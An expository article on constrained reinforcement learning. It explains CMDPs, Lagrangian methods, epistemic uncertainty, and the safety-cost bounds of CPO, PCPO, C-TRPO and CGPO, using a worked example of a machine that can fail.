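# Constrained policy optimisation under model uncertainty: from errors in learned dynamics to bounds on safety costs

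## Constraints, value functions and two kinds of uncertainty

Constrained policy optimisation is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program or robot that acts) learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The constrained version adds a safety cost and requires the agent to keep the expected total cost below a fixed limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the CPO algorithm, gives the example of a robot arm that learns to assemble a product in a factory. Some of the movements it might try would damage the plant or injure people nearby, so the arm cannot be left free to try every movement.

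The agent rarely knows in advance how its environment responds to its actions, so it has to estimate this from data and use the estimate to predict a policy's safety cost. If the estimate is wrong, the predicted cost is wrong too, and a policy predicted to be safe may exceed the limit in use. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) states a strict version of the safety requirement, in which a learner may perform badly while it learns but must be safe in every episode, including the first ones, when it has the least data.

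### States, policies and values

The usual mathematical description is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the environment is in state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with transition probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The agent chooses actions according to a policy π, where π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. Each step gives a reward r(s, a) and, in the constrained version, a cost c(s, a).

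To compare policies one has to add up rewards over a long future. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, scales down each later step, so that a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its face value. With γ = 0.9, something ten steps away counts for about a third. The reward value of a state is the expected discounted sum from there on:

V(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s.

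The cost value C(s) is the same sum with c in place of r. Both values depend on the policy. V(π) and C(π) are the values of policy π from the starting state.

A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is then the problem

maximise V(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the limit. There can be several costs, each with its own limit. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), whose publisher, Routledge, lists delays, loss probabilities and throughputs among the competing objectives it treats. These are the concerns of someone who runs a communications network, and it is worth remembering that the framework did not begin with robots or with safety in particular.

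The algorithms also rely heavily on the advantage of an action, which is the value of taking that action once and following the policy afterwards, minus the value of following the policy from the start. There is one advantage for reward and another for cost, and a positive cost advantage means that the action has a higher expected cost than following the policy.

### A machine that can fail

A very small CMDP can show most of what can go wrong. A machine starts out working and fails with probability q at each step. A working machine incurs no cost. A failed machine stays failed, earns no reward and incurs a cost of 1 per step.

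The probability q depends on the policy, because the operator can run the machine slowly or fast. Suppose for now that the operator knows that a slow step earns 1 and has a 0.01 probability of failure, while a fast step earns 1.5 and has a 0.02 probability. A policy that runs fast on a share x of the working steps, chosen at random, then has q = 0.01 + 0.01x.

The cost value takes two lines. Once the machine has failed, the cost is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 1/(1−γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9. A working machine costs nothing now, and one step later it has failed with probability q and still works with probability 1−q. So

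C(working) = γ [ q/(1−γ) + (1−q) C(working) ],

and collecting the terms in C(working) gives

C(working) = γq / ((1−γ)(1−γ(1−q))).

The limit d is 1.4 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A similar calculation gives the reward value, which is the average earnings per working step divided by 1−γ(1−q).

| Share of fast steps | q | Reward value | Cost value | Within the limit of 1.4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
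| None | 0.010 | 9.17 | 0.826 | Yes |
| Half | 0.015 | 11.01 | 1.189 | Yes |
| 81% | 0.0181 | 12.08 | 1.400 | Exactly |
| All | 0.020 | 12.71 | 1.525 | No |

Under the policy that always runs slowly, taking one fast step and then returning to slow running has a cost of 0.9 × (0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 0.8257) = 0.9083, so the cost advantage of the fast step is 0.9083 − 0.8257 = 0.0826. Switching to fast running permanently adds much more, about 0.70, because the extra risk recurs at every step for as long as the machine works. An algorithm that evaluates a new policy by one-step advantages has to account for that difference.

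### Putting a price on the constraint

A CMDP with finitely many states and actions and known transition probabilities is not hard to solve. One can optimise the occupancy measure, which is the expected discounted number of times each action is taken in each state, and then recover the policy from it. Let u be the count for slow steps and w the count for fast ones. The machine works at the first step and at each later step it survives to reach, so u + w = 1 + 0.9(0.99u + 0.98w). The reward value is u + 1.5w. A failure at the next step costs 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the cost value is 0.09u + 0.18w. These expressions are all linear in u and w, so a standard linear programming routine can find the best pair within the cost limit, u = 1.64 and w = 6.96. Dividing each count by their sum gives the policy, which runs fast on 81% of steps.

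The answer is a mixture because of the constraint. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), which sets out results from Altman's book, shows with a two-state example that a CMDP may require the agent to randomise. The best policy may also depend on where the agent starts. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves, for costs averaged over the long run, that with K constraints the agent never needs to randomise in more than K states. The machine has one constraint and only one state that offers a choice of actions.

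Linear programming does not scale to a robot with continuous joint angles, as Achiam and colleagues point out, and most learning algorithms rely on a different device, the Lagrangian. Instead of forbidding a breach of the limit, one charges for it at a price λ ≥ 0 per unit:

L(π, λ) = V(π) − λ(C(π) − d).

For a fixed multiplier λ, this is an ordinary problem with a single reward, r − λc, and any standard method applies. Its best score is an upper bound on the reward value of every policy within the limit, because the penalty is λ times the excess over the limit, which is zero or negative for such a policy. For the machine, a multiplier of 2 gives a bound of 12.46 and a multiplier of 10 gives 14.92. The lowest bound, 12.08, occurs at a multiplier of about 5.06 and equals the reward value of the 81% policy.

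This agreement between the lowest bound and the true optimum is called strong duality. For finite problems it follows directly from the linear programme, as *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) shows. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove it for continuous states and actions. The result is not obvious, because the value is not a concave function of the policy, and non-concave problems usually have a duality gap. Their proof uses the fact that any weighted average of two occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some policy, so the set of achievable reward and cost values is convex. The theorem requires bounded rewards and costs, and it requires Slater's condition, which says that at least one policy meets the limit with room to spare, as slow running does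 at 0.826 against a limit of 1.4. It also requires a single known model; *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where a gap opens once the model may vary.

Training on r − λc with a fixed weight λ cannot always replace a constraint. In the machine example, the best policy for any λ below 5.06 is to run fast all the time, with a cost value of 1.525. For any λ above 5.06, the best policy is to run slowly all the time, with a cost value of 0.826. At exactly 5.06, every mixture of the two scores the same, so a learner may still settle on the policy that breaks the limit. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* makes this point in general. Paternain and colleagues add the practical problem that there is no simple relation between the weight a designer puts on a cost and the cost that results.

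The usual remedy is to adjust the Lagrange multiplier during training, raising it when the cost value is above the limit and lowering it when the cost value is below. There is some disagreement about how fast to adjust it. Paternain and colleagues consider algorithms in which the policy changes quickly and the multiplier slowly, and show that these converge to the optimum under mild assumptions. The blog post simulates the same arrangement on a problem with one state and two actions. The multiplier settles, but the policy keeps swinging from one extreme to the other. This does not contradict the duality theorem, but it shows that the multiplier can reach the right value without the policy becoming optimal.

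### Randomness and ignorance

So far the operator has known the failure probabilities. In practice somebody has to estimate them, which involves two kinds of uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate them by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may be equally unsure of both answers, but only the second doubt can be removed, by looking the word up in a dictionary. Uncertainty due to chance is called aleatoric, and uncertainty due to lack of knowledge is called epistemic.

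In a sequential decision problem, as Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*, explain, aleatoric uncertainty has two sources, the random transitions of the environment and the agent's own random choice of actions. Take a machine whose q is 0.015 and known to be so. It has a 1.5% chance of failing at the very first step, which costs 9 in discounted terms, and a 47% chance of lasting at least fifty steps, after which any failure costs less than 0.05. The cost value of 1.189 is the average over all these histories. Since the constraint applies to the average, aleatoric uncertainty does not by itself make it doubtful whether a policy meets the limit. (Whether an average is the right thing to limit is another matter.)

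Epistemic uncertainty does make it doubtful whether the policy meets the limit. Suppose nobody knows q for the half-and-half policy, but a fleet of identical machines has logged 1,000 working steps under it, with 15 failures. The best single estimate of q is 0.015, which gives a predicted cost value of 1.189, comfortably below the limit. Yet if the true q were 0.02, a log of this length would still contain 15 or fewer failures about 15% of the time, and the true cost value would be 1.525. The cost value depends on both the policy and the transition probabilities, and Luis and colleagues write it as a function of both. When the transition probabilities are unknown, C(π) has a range of possible values, some of them above the limit.

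A log a hundred times as long, with the same failure rate, would almost rule out 0.02. Textbooks call epistemic uncertainty reducible in this sense, but Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that the division between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on how one describes the problem. Adding a feature to the data can make outcomes predictable that had looked random. A vibration sensor might do this for the machine, if vibration gives warning of a failure.

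Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, raises a different objection that matters more for safety. Young constructs a problem with two regions and a hidden bit. In the first region every outcome is a fair coin flip independent of the bit, and in the second every outcome equals the bit. All the training data come from the first region, and however many observations one collects there, the uncertainty about the second region stays at its maximum. That uncertainty is epistemic, and a single observation from the second region would remove it.

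The machine has the same structure. A log of slow running, however long, contains no information about how often the machine fails when it runs fast, unless one assumes some connection between the two speeds. But an agent trying to earn more reward has a strong incentive to run the machine fast, where it has the least data. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) reviews a wider dispute about whether the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is worth keeping at all. The distinction seems useful for a limit on expected cost, since the expectation already averages over aleatoric uncertainty but leaves epistemic uncertainty in place.

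*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) analyses how much data a learner needs in finite problems with S states, A actions and H steps per episode. A learner that is allowed to exceed the constraint limit by a small amount ε can find a policy within ε of the best in roughly SAH³/ε² episodes, which matches the lower bound for unconstrained problems. If the final policy must not exceed the limit at all, the learner needs roughly SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes, where the Slater constant ζ measures how much room the constraint leaves. The stricter requirement therefore multiplies the number of episodes needed by H²/ζ², which is large when episodes are long or when even the safest policy only just meets the limit.

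Training a policy under these conditions raises three questions. The first is how an algorithm can enforce the limit when it changes the policy in steps and sees the cost of each new policy only after the change. The second is how an error in a learned model affects the cost value that the agent predicts with it. An error of half a percentage point in q was enough to move the machine's cost value from 1.189 to 1.525. The third is how far the true cost value can exceed the limit of 1.4 when the predicted value is 1.4 or less.

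## Constrained policy optimisation with costs measured on the real system

An agent that can measure the cost of its current policy does not need a learned model to predict that cost. It only needs to predict how the cost will change when it alters the policy, and for a small change the data it has just collected may be enough. Achiam and colleagues built CPO on this idea. One advantage is that a cost measured on the real system reflects everything the environment does, including effects an engineer would not have thought to model. Another is that a policy with some randomness tries other actions as it runs, so the agent does not need separate experiments to learn about them. For example, a machine that runs fast on a randomly chosen half of its working steps produces data about both speeds.

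Changes in the states visited are harder to correct for than changes in the actions chosen. A new policy takes the agent to different states, or to the same states in different proportions, and the old policy's data do not show how often the new policy will visit each state. Most of the theory behind CPO concerns the size of the resulting error.

### Predicting the cost of a policy that has never run

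Let π be the current policy and π′ a candidate to replace it. Write A(s, a) for the cost advantage under π, and ρ(s) for the discounted share of time that π spends in state s:

ρ(s) = (1−γ) [ Pr(s₀ = s) + γ Pr(s₁ = s) + γ² Pr(s₂ = s) + … ].

The factor 1−γ makes the shares add up to 1. Let ρ′ be the same distribution under π′. The starting point is an identity that Kakade and Langford published in 2002:

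C(π′) − C(π) = E[ A(s, a) ] / (1−γ), with s drawn from ρ′ and a from π′.

The proof uses a sum in which the intermediate terms cancel. On average, the advantage of an action is its immediate cost, plus γ times the cost value of the next state, minus the cost value of the present state, where both cost values assume that the agent follows π. When the discounted advantages are added along a run of π′, each intermediate cost value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum is therefore the discounted cost of the run minus the cost value of the starting state under π.

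The machine illustrates the identity. If it always runs fast, its discounted number of working steps is 1/(1−0.9×0.98) = 8.47. Each fast step has a cost advantage of 0.0826 under the slow policy, and 8.47 × 0.0826 = 0.70, which is the whole increase in cost value from slow running to fast.

The identity is exact, but an agent cannot use it directly, since the only way to learn ρ′ is to run π′. CPO therefore puts ρ in its place:

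C(π′) ≈ C(π) + E[ A(s, a) ] / (1−γ), with s drawn from ρ and a from π′.

The agent can estimate every term on the right-hand side from runs of π, weighting each recorded action by π′(a | s)/π(a | s) to allow for the different action probabilities. The approximation is correct to first order, so its error vanishes faster than the change in policy. In the machine example, the approximation uses the slow policy's 9.17 working steps instead of the fast policy's 8.47, so it predicts a cost value of 1.583 for running fast all the time. The true value is lower, at 1.525, because a machine that runs fast fails sooner and has fewer working steps that carry the extra risk.

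An overestimate does no harm to safety, but the approximation can also underestimate the cost. Suppose a fast step heats the machine, a slow step cools it, and only a fast step on a hot machine can make it fail. The machine is never hot under the slow policy. One fast step followed by slow running is harmless, so the cost advantage is zero in every state the slow policy visits. The approximation therefore predicts no increase in cost however often the new policy runs fast, which is wrong because two fast steps in a row can make the machine fail.

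### A penalty on the change of policy

The error comes from averaging the advantage over ρ when the identity calls for ρ′. It cannot exceed

ε × Σ |ρ′(s) − ρ(s)| / (1−γ),

where the sum runs over all states and ε is the largest absolute value, in any state, of the expected cost advantage of π′. In the overheating machine the hot state counts towards ε even though the slow policy never reaches it.

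It remains to limit the distance between the two state distributions. Achiam and colleagues do this in terms of the total variation distance between the policies in each state,

D_TV(s) = ½ Σ |π′(a | s) − π(a | s)|, summed over actions.

D_TV in a state is the amount of probability that the new policy moves from some actions to others. If the old policy never runs the machine fast in the working state and the new policy runs it fast on 10% of steps there, D_TV in that state is 0.1. Achiam and colleagues show that the sum of |ρ′(s) − ρ(s)| over all states is at most 2γ/(1−γ) times the average of D_TV over the states that π visits.

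Their proof writes the difference in matrix form as

ρ′ − ρ = γ (I − γM′)⁻¹ (M′ − M) ρ,

where M and M′ hold the state-to-state transition probabilities under π and π′. The inverse adds up the consequences of a changed action over all later steps and contributes at most 1/(1−γ). The entries of M′ − M are sums of P(s′ | s, a) times the change in the probability of action a. Both policies face the same P, so the whole difference comes from the actions, and it contributes at most twice the average of D_TV. The result is

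C(π′) ≤ C(π) + E[ A(s, a) ] / (1−γ) + 2γε/(1−γ)² × E[ D_TV(s) ],

with s drawn from ρ throughout.

Earlier bounds of this type used the largest divergence over all states instead of the average. The average is more practical because an agent can estimate it from the states it visits, while the maximum may occur in a state it has never seen.

One more step connects the bound to the algorithm. Trust region methods limit the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which for two policies in state s is

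D_KL(s) = Σ π′(a | s) ln( π′(a | s)/π(a | s) ).

D_TV is at most √(D_KL/2) by Pinsker's inequality, and the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average by Jensen's inequality. So if the average KL divergence is at most δ, the average of D_TV is at most √(δ/2).

### The worst-case bound

CPO chooses the policy with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is within the limit and whose average KL divergence from the current policy is at most δ. For such an update the predicted cost is at most d, and only the penalty term remains to be added. This gives Proposition 2 of Achiam and colleagues:

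C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1−γ)².

Here d is the limit on the cost value and δ is the size of the trust region. One factor of 1/(1−γ) turns a per-step average into a total over the future, and the other arises because a changed action affects all later states. Their product is 100 for the machine's discount factor of 0.9 and 40,000 for the 0.995 that Achiam and colleagues used in their experiments. The term ε shrinks as the new policy approaches the old one, since a policy has an expected advantage of zero over itself. But ε is a maximum over all states, so an agent cannot compute it from its own data.

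The proposition only bounds how far the cost can exceed the limit d. Achiam and colleagues first derive a stricter update, which requires the predicted cost plus the penalty to stay within d. This guarantees that every policy meets the limit, provided the first one does, but with a discount factor close to 1 the penalty is so steep that the policy would hardly move. CPO gives up part of the guarantee to allow steps of a useful size.

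The bound also covers only the change of policy and assumes that the environment's dynamics stay fixed. If the operator takes C(π) and the advantages from a learned model instead of from measurements, the proposition limits the cost in the model and has no term for the difference between the model and the machine. For example, if the failure probability of a fast step is 0.02 in the model but 0.025 in reality, the policy that runs fast on 81% of steps has a cost value of 1.40 in the model and 1.66 in reality. A smaller δ does not correct this error. The same problem arises without a model if the environment changes after the measurement, for example because the machine wears.

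### The algorithm in practice

CPO works very well on the machine when measurements are exact. It has to start from a policy with some randomness, because a policy that never runs fast has infinite KL divergence from any policy that sometimes does. Starting from 50% fast running, with δ = 0.01, the first four updates raise the share to 58%, 65%, 72% and 79%. The trust region would allow about 85% at the fifth update, but the cost constraint stops it at 81%, the optimum. The cost value never exceeds 1.4 during these updates.

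A robot's policy is a neural network with thousands of parameters, and for that CPO needs approximations. Let z be the change in the parameters. CPO replaces the predicted reward and the predicted cost by straight-line approximations around the current policy. The KL divergence and its slope are both zero at z = 0, so the first useful approximation to it is quadratic. The update becomes

maximise gᵀz, subject to c + bᵀz ≤ 0 and ½ zᵀHz ≤ δ,

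where g is the gradient of the reward, b is the gradient of the cost, c is the current cost value minus the limit, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence (the Fisher information matrix).

This problem is convex and has very few constraints, so it is easier to solve through its dual, which has one unknown for each constraint and one for the trust region. With a single cost, a formula gives the two unknowns λ and ν directly, and the update is

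z = H⁻¹(g − νb)/λ.

λ sets the length of the step, and ν is the weight on cost, like the Lagrange multiplier of the previous section. ν is zero for the machine's first four updates and positive for the fifth. A method that adjusts the multiplier gradually may lag behind a quickly changing policy. CPO avoids this lag by calculating ν from scratch at every update.

Inverting the matrix H at every update would take a great deal of computation. The network for the four-legged robot in the 2017 experiments has about 4,500 parameters, so H has about 20 million entries. CPO instead uses the conjugate gradient method, which approximates H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b by multiplying a series of vectors by H, without forming the inverse.

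Because of these approximations, the proposed step may violate the constraints. CPO then uses a backtracking line search, which repeatedly shortens the step until the estimated cost and the estimated KL divergence are both acceptable. This check uses the old policy's data and the approximate cost formula. CPO does not run the new policy before adopting it, so the line search does not protect against errors in the formula.

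Sometimes no policy in the trust region meets the limit, usually because an earlier bad step or a poor starting policy has left the cost too high. CPO then ignores the reward and takes the step

z = −√( 2δ / (bᵀH⁻¹b) ) H⁻¹b,

which lowers the cost as fast as the trust region allows. For a machine that starts at 95% fast running, with a cost value of 1.49, there are three such recovery steps, to 91%, 87% and just over 81%. Only after these does an update exist that meets the limit. The machine is over the limit the whole time.

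### Cost shaping

Achiam and colleagues recommend a margin of safety on top of all this. They replace the cost c(s, a) by a larger one,

c⁺(s, a, s′) = c(s, a, s′) + Δ(s, a, s′), with Δ ≥ 0,

and apply the limit to the total of c⁺. In their experiments the agent pays a cost of 1 for each step in an unsafe state, and Δ is the estimated probability that it will enter an unsafe state within the next few steps. The estimate comes from a small neural network with one hidden layer of 32 units, which they retrain at every iteration on the agent's recent experience. This has the further advantage of giving the agent a signal before anything goes wrong, where the original cost is zero until the moment of failure.

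This failure predictor is the only part of the original method that uses a learned model of what will happen. (CPO also trains networks to estimate values and advantages, but these only summarise the rewards and costs of the current policy.) Errors in the predictor can remove the margin or reduce reward unnecessarily, but they cannot loosen the original constraint. Because Δ is never negative, any policy that keeps the total of c⁺ within the limit also keeps the true cost within it. This guarantee does not hold if a learned model replaces the measured cost.

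The waste can be considerable. If the operator added the probability that the machine will fail within five steps to the cost of each working step, the limit of 1.4 would permit fast running on about 11% of steps instead of 81%. The operator therefore needs to choose the weight on Δ carefully. Achiam and colleagues reduced it from 1 to 0.01 for one of their tasks.

### The experiments of 2017

Achiam and colleagues first tested CPO in simulation, on two tasks. In Circle, the agent earns reward for running round a wide circle but has to stay within a strip narrower than the circle, and it incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside the strip. In Gather, the agent earns 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb. They trained three agents: a point mass, a four-legged robot called the ant, and a simple humanoid, which did only the Circle task. The limits on cost ranged from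 0.1 for the point mass in Gather to 10 for the ant and the humanoid in Circle. Each update used 50,000 or 100,000 steps of experience.

CPO kept the cost close to the limit in every task, and for the point mass it followed the limit almost exactly. An unconstrained trust region method broke the limits, which confirmed that the constraints conflicted with the reward. Most published curves show the shaped cost c⁺ because the algorithm constrained that cost. In a separate comparison on the true cost, CPO nearly met the limit without shaping, and shaping removed almost all of the remaining excess.

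Achiam and colleagues compared CPO mainly with primal–dual optimisation, which slightly adjusts the Lagrange multiplier after each update. They gave it the same trust region steps as CPO. It usually ended with a policy within the cost limit but did not stay within the limit during training. In the ant's Circle task, the cost was roughly acceptable until about iteration 350, when the ant learned to run. The multiplier that had been adequate for a slow ant was then too small, and the cost rose sharply before the multiplier could adjust. Starting with a multiplier of 1,000 kept the point mass safe but considerably reduced its reward.

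They also tried fixed penalties of 1, 5 and 50 per unit of cost. With a penalty of 1, the ant maximised its reward but incurred enormous costs. At 5, it minimised its cost but never learned to earn any reward. The machine's best policy jumps in the same way at a multiplier of 5.06.

These results are good evidence that recomputing the Lagrange multiplier at every update works better than adjusting it slowly, at least on tasks of this kind. For the ant and the humanoid, however, one setting of the cost-advantage estimator made the estimated cost gradient far too large, so the algorithm took unsafe steps. Achiam and colleagues found a better setting by trial and error. Proposition 2 does not cover this kind of error because it assumes exact advantages.

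A batch of 50,000 working steps with the machine's half-and-half policy would include about 750 failures. These cost nothing in a simulator, but on a factory floor the operator would have to pay for all of them to measure the cost value accurately, and would have to do so again at the next update.

### Getting back within the limit

Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, object that once CPO has broken the cost limit, its recovery step ignores the reward and may take many updates to bring the cost down. Their algorithm, PCPO, splits each update in two. It first takes the best step for reward within the trust region, ignoring the cost. It then projects the resulting policy onto the set of policies whose predicted cost is within the limit, which means choosing the closest policy in that set. The update has a solution whenever the set is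 not empty.

The machine that starts at 95% fast running shows the benefit. PCPO first raises the share slightly and then projects it down to about 81% in a single update, with a cost value of 1.399. CPO needed three recovery steps to get nearly as far. But the projection goes well outside the trust region, to a KL divergence about eleven times δ. The worst-case bound of Yang and colleagues reflects this. If the current policy meets the limit, the bound is the same as CPO's. If it does not, the term δ becomes δ + αh², where h is the excess over the limit and α depends on the cost gradient and on H. The guarantee is therefore weakest after a large breach, when the operator would most like to have one. (A detail for anyone implementing the method: *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022) gives PCPO's constraint with the factor 1/(1−γ), which is missing from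 the original statement of the algorithm although its proof uses it.)

Yang and colleagues compared the two algorithms on Circle and Gather and on two traffic problems. In one of the traffic problems, the agent controls traffic lights and must not keep any light red for more than seven seconds. Averaged over all the tasks, PCPO had 3.5 times less constraint violation and about 15% more reward than the earlier methods. For the point mass, PCPO had 66 times less violation than CPO in Circle and 15 times less in Gather, at equal reward. Using ordinary distance between parameters for the projection kept the cost lower, while using KL divergence gave steadier improvement in reward.

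PCPO's reward has compared less well with CPO's in later tests. In *Embedding Safety into RL*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) ran both algorithms on a newer version of the ant, which earns reward for distance and incurs a cost for moving too fast. What they call cost regret, the total excess over the cost limit during training, was 1,324 for CPO and 251 for PCPO. But the final PCPO policy earned a reward of only 1,710, against 3,107 for CPO, so a projection that restores safety quickly can evidently undo much of what the agent has learned.

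### Trust regions without unsafe policies

In practice, CPO tends to exceed the cost limit, recover and exceed it again. Milosevic and colleagues attribute this to the shape of its trust region. The KL divergence does not depend on cost, so a trust region near the limit includes both policies that satisfy it and policies that violate it. The cost constraint affects the update only when the policy is about to cross the limit, and the update then relies on a noisy estimate of the cost.

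Their own algorithm, C-TRPO, builds the limit into the measure of distance. Let m = d − C(π) be the current margin below the limit and let y be the change in cost that a new policy would bring. C-TRPO measures the distance to the new policy as the average KL divergence plus β times

y − (m − y) ln( m/(m − y) ),

and treats the distance as infinite if y reaches m or more. The extra term is zero when the cost does not change, and it becomes steeper without limit as y approaches m. (Milosevic and colleagues multiply all values by 1−γ, which changes the scale but not the argument.) The trust region therefore flattens against the limit, and updates tend to run alongside it instead of straight towards it. As β goes to zero the method turns into CPO.

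If the agent knew the true cost of each candidate policy, an exact version of this method that started from a safe policy would never break the limit. Assuming that the network can represent every policy, Milosevic and colleagues prove a similar result for a continuous-time version and show that it also converges to the best safe policy. The working algorithm has to predict y from the old policy's states, as CPO does. Its trust region contains only policies that it predicts to be safe, and its worst-case bound has the same error term as CPO's, with a somewhat smaller δ.

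C-TRPO therefore still needs a recovery step, and Milosevic and colleagues make a useful change to it. After a breach, the algorithm reduces the cost to 80% of the limit before it returns to improving reward. For the machine, this means a cost of 1.12, or about 40% fast running. The delay prevents the policy from hovering at the limit and breaking it again at the next update, though it reduces reward somewhat.

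They tested C-TRPO against nine other algorithms on four locomotion and four navigation tasks. On the ant task, it had a cost regret of 244, slightly below PCPO's, and a reward of 3,099, almost the same as CPO's. Its reduction in cost regret relative to CPO depended heavily on the task. On a running task with the half-cheetah robot, its cost regret was 105, compared with CPO's 1,142, with no loss of reward. On three of the four navigation tasks, its cost regret was within 4% of CPO's, and on one of those it was slightly higher. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, likewise found that CPO and C-TRPO each finished above the cost limit on three of four navigation tasks.

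Milosevic and colleagues ran C-TRPO and CPO with and without the longer recovery to check whether it explained the improvement. C-TRPO without the longer recovery still had a lower cost regret than CPO with it, so the new trust region itself contributes to the improvement. They also added artificial noise to the cost estimates on the ant task, and the cost regret rose with the noise, as one would expect of a method that changes the shape of the step but relies on the same measurements.

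### Costs over a fixed number of steps

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) object to the cost formula itself. Most benchmarks limit the undiscounted sum of costs over an episode of fixed length. Algorithms in the CPO family still apply CPO's formula to them, although it requires a discount factor below 1 and an infinite horizon.

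The machine example illustrates the mismatch. Suppose an episode lasts 50 steps and the limit applies to the total number of steps on which the machine is out of order. A failure during the first step adds 49 to that total and a failure during the last step adds nothing, but the discounted formula with γ = 0.9 assigns a cost of 9 to both. A discount factor closer to 1 reduces the mismatch but does not remove it. The 2017 experiments used 0.995, which weights a cost at the end of the humanoid's 1,000-step run at less than 1% of its undiscounted value.

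Dai and colleagues measured the consequences in a simple problem where the agent moves along a line and the cost depends on its position. They compared the predicted change in total cost with the actual change after each update. The relative error of the advantage-based prediction was above 1.0. Always predicting no change would give a relative error of exactly 1.0, so the advantage-based prediction was less accurate than assuming that the cost stayed the same.

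The error in CPO's estimate comes from predicting the next policy's cost, not from measuring the current policy's cost. An agent can always check whether its current policy meets the limit by adding up that policy's undiscounted costs. Smaller steps reduce the effect of the prediction error, but they require more updates, and each update needs a new batch of measurements.

Dai and colleagues propose an alternative, CGPO, which predicts the next policy's cost as the current cost plus the parameter change times the gradient of the total cost. It obtains that gradient by differentiating through the whole episode, from the costs back to the policy's parameters. The prediction error is at most half the squared length of the parameter change times the largest second derivative of the cost between the old and new parameters. This bound contains no discount factor. Because the second derivative is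 as hard to know as CPO's ε, CGPO adjusts its trust region by comparing the room left below the cost limit with its latest prediction error. It takes smaller steps when the room is small relative to the error.

Dai and colleagues tested CGPO on four simulated robot tasks and measured what proportion of updates near the limit broke it. On the robot arm task, the proportion was 14% for CGPO and 31% for CPO, and on the ant it was 6% and 25%. The difference was much smaller on the easiest task, balancing a pole on a cart, at 4% and 6%.

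To differentiate through an episode, the algorithm needs to know how each state changes with the action before it. The main experiments used a simulator that supplies these derivatives, and the predictions were less accurate for the half-cheetah, whose movements are less smooth. A real machine does not supply derivatives, so Dai and colleagues train a neural network to predict the next state and differentiate through that instead. They tried this on two tasks, where it improved the reward and kept the cost within the limit, although they describe the gradients from their simple network as imprecise. An operator who uses this method on a real machine is again predicting costs with a learned model, and Proposition 2 does not cover that model's errors.

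## How an error in the model becomes an error in predicted cost

CPO needs a new batch of real measurements at every update, and collecting each batch means more real failures. A learned dynamics model lets the operator reuse old batches, because it describes only the environment. The outcome of a fast step is informative whichever policy chose it. The operator can pool all the old logs, estimate the transition probabilities, and simulate as many runs of a new policy as the computer allows. Simulated failures harm nobody, and the operator can reject a policy that looks dangerous without running it in the real environment.

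But simulating more runs only makes the estimate of the model's cost more precise, and the model may differ from the real machine. If the half-and-half policy's failure probability is 0.015 in the model but 0.02 in reality, the predicted cost value stays at 1.189 however many runs the operator simulates. The operator then accepts a policy whose true cost value, 1.525, exceeds the limit.

### The simulation lemma

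Fix a policy, and assume that the agent knows the cost of each step, so that only the transition probabilities can be wrong. Let P be the matrix whose entry in row s and column s′ is the probability that the real environment moves from s to s′ under this policy, and let P̂ be the same matrix in the model. The true and predicted cost values, written as vectors with one entry per state, satisfy

C = c + γPC and Ĉ = c + γP̂Ĉ.

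Subtracting one equation from the other, and then adding and subtracting γP̂C, gives

Ĉ − C = γP̂(Ĉ − C) + γ(P̂ − P)C.

The unknown gap appears on both sides. Collecting it on the left gives the simulation lemma:

Ĉ − C = γ(I − γP̂)⁻¹(P̂ − P)C.

In *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, a University of Washington course lecture, Jamieson proves the same identity for action values.

The factor (P̂ − P)C gives, for each state, the amount by which the model's one-step error changes the expected cost value of the next state. The inverse matrix adds up these amounts over a simulated run, weighting each state by the discounted number of times the run visits it. The γ in front appears because the error affects the next state, not the present one.

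In the machine example, the model moves 0.005 of probability from the failed state, which has a cost value of 10, to the working state, which has a cost value of 1.525. The one-step error is therefore 0.005 × (1.525 − 10) = −0.0424. In the model, the machine works for 8.81 discounted steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total error is 0.9 × 8.81 × (−0.0424) = −0.336, which equals the model's predicted cost of 1.189 minus the true cost of 1.525.

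A model error therefore affects the predicted cost only if it confuses states with different cost values. If the machine had an indicator light with no effect on failures, the model could mispredict the light at every step and still predict the cost perfectly. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. The dangerous errors occur in states the policy often visits and replace next states that have high cost values with ones that have low cost values.

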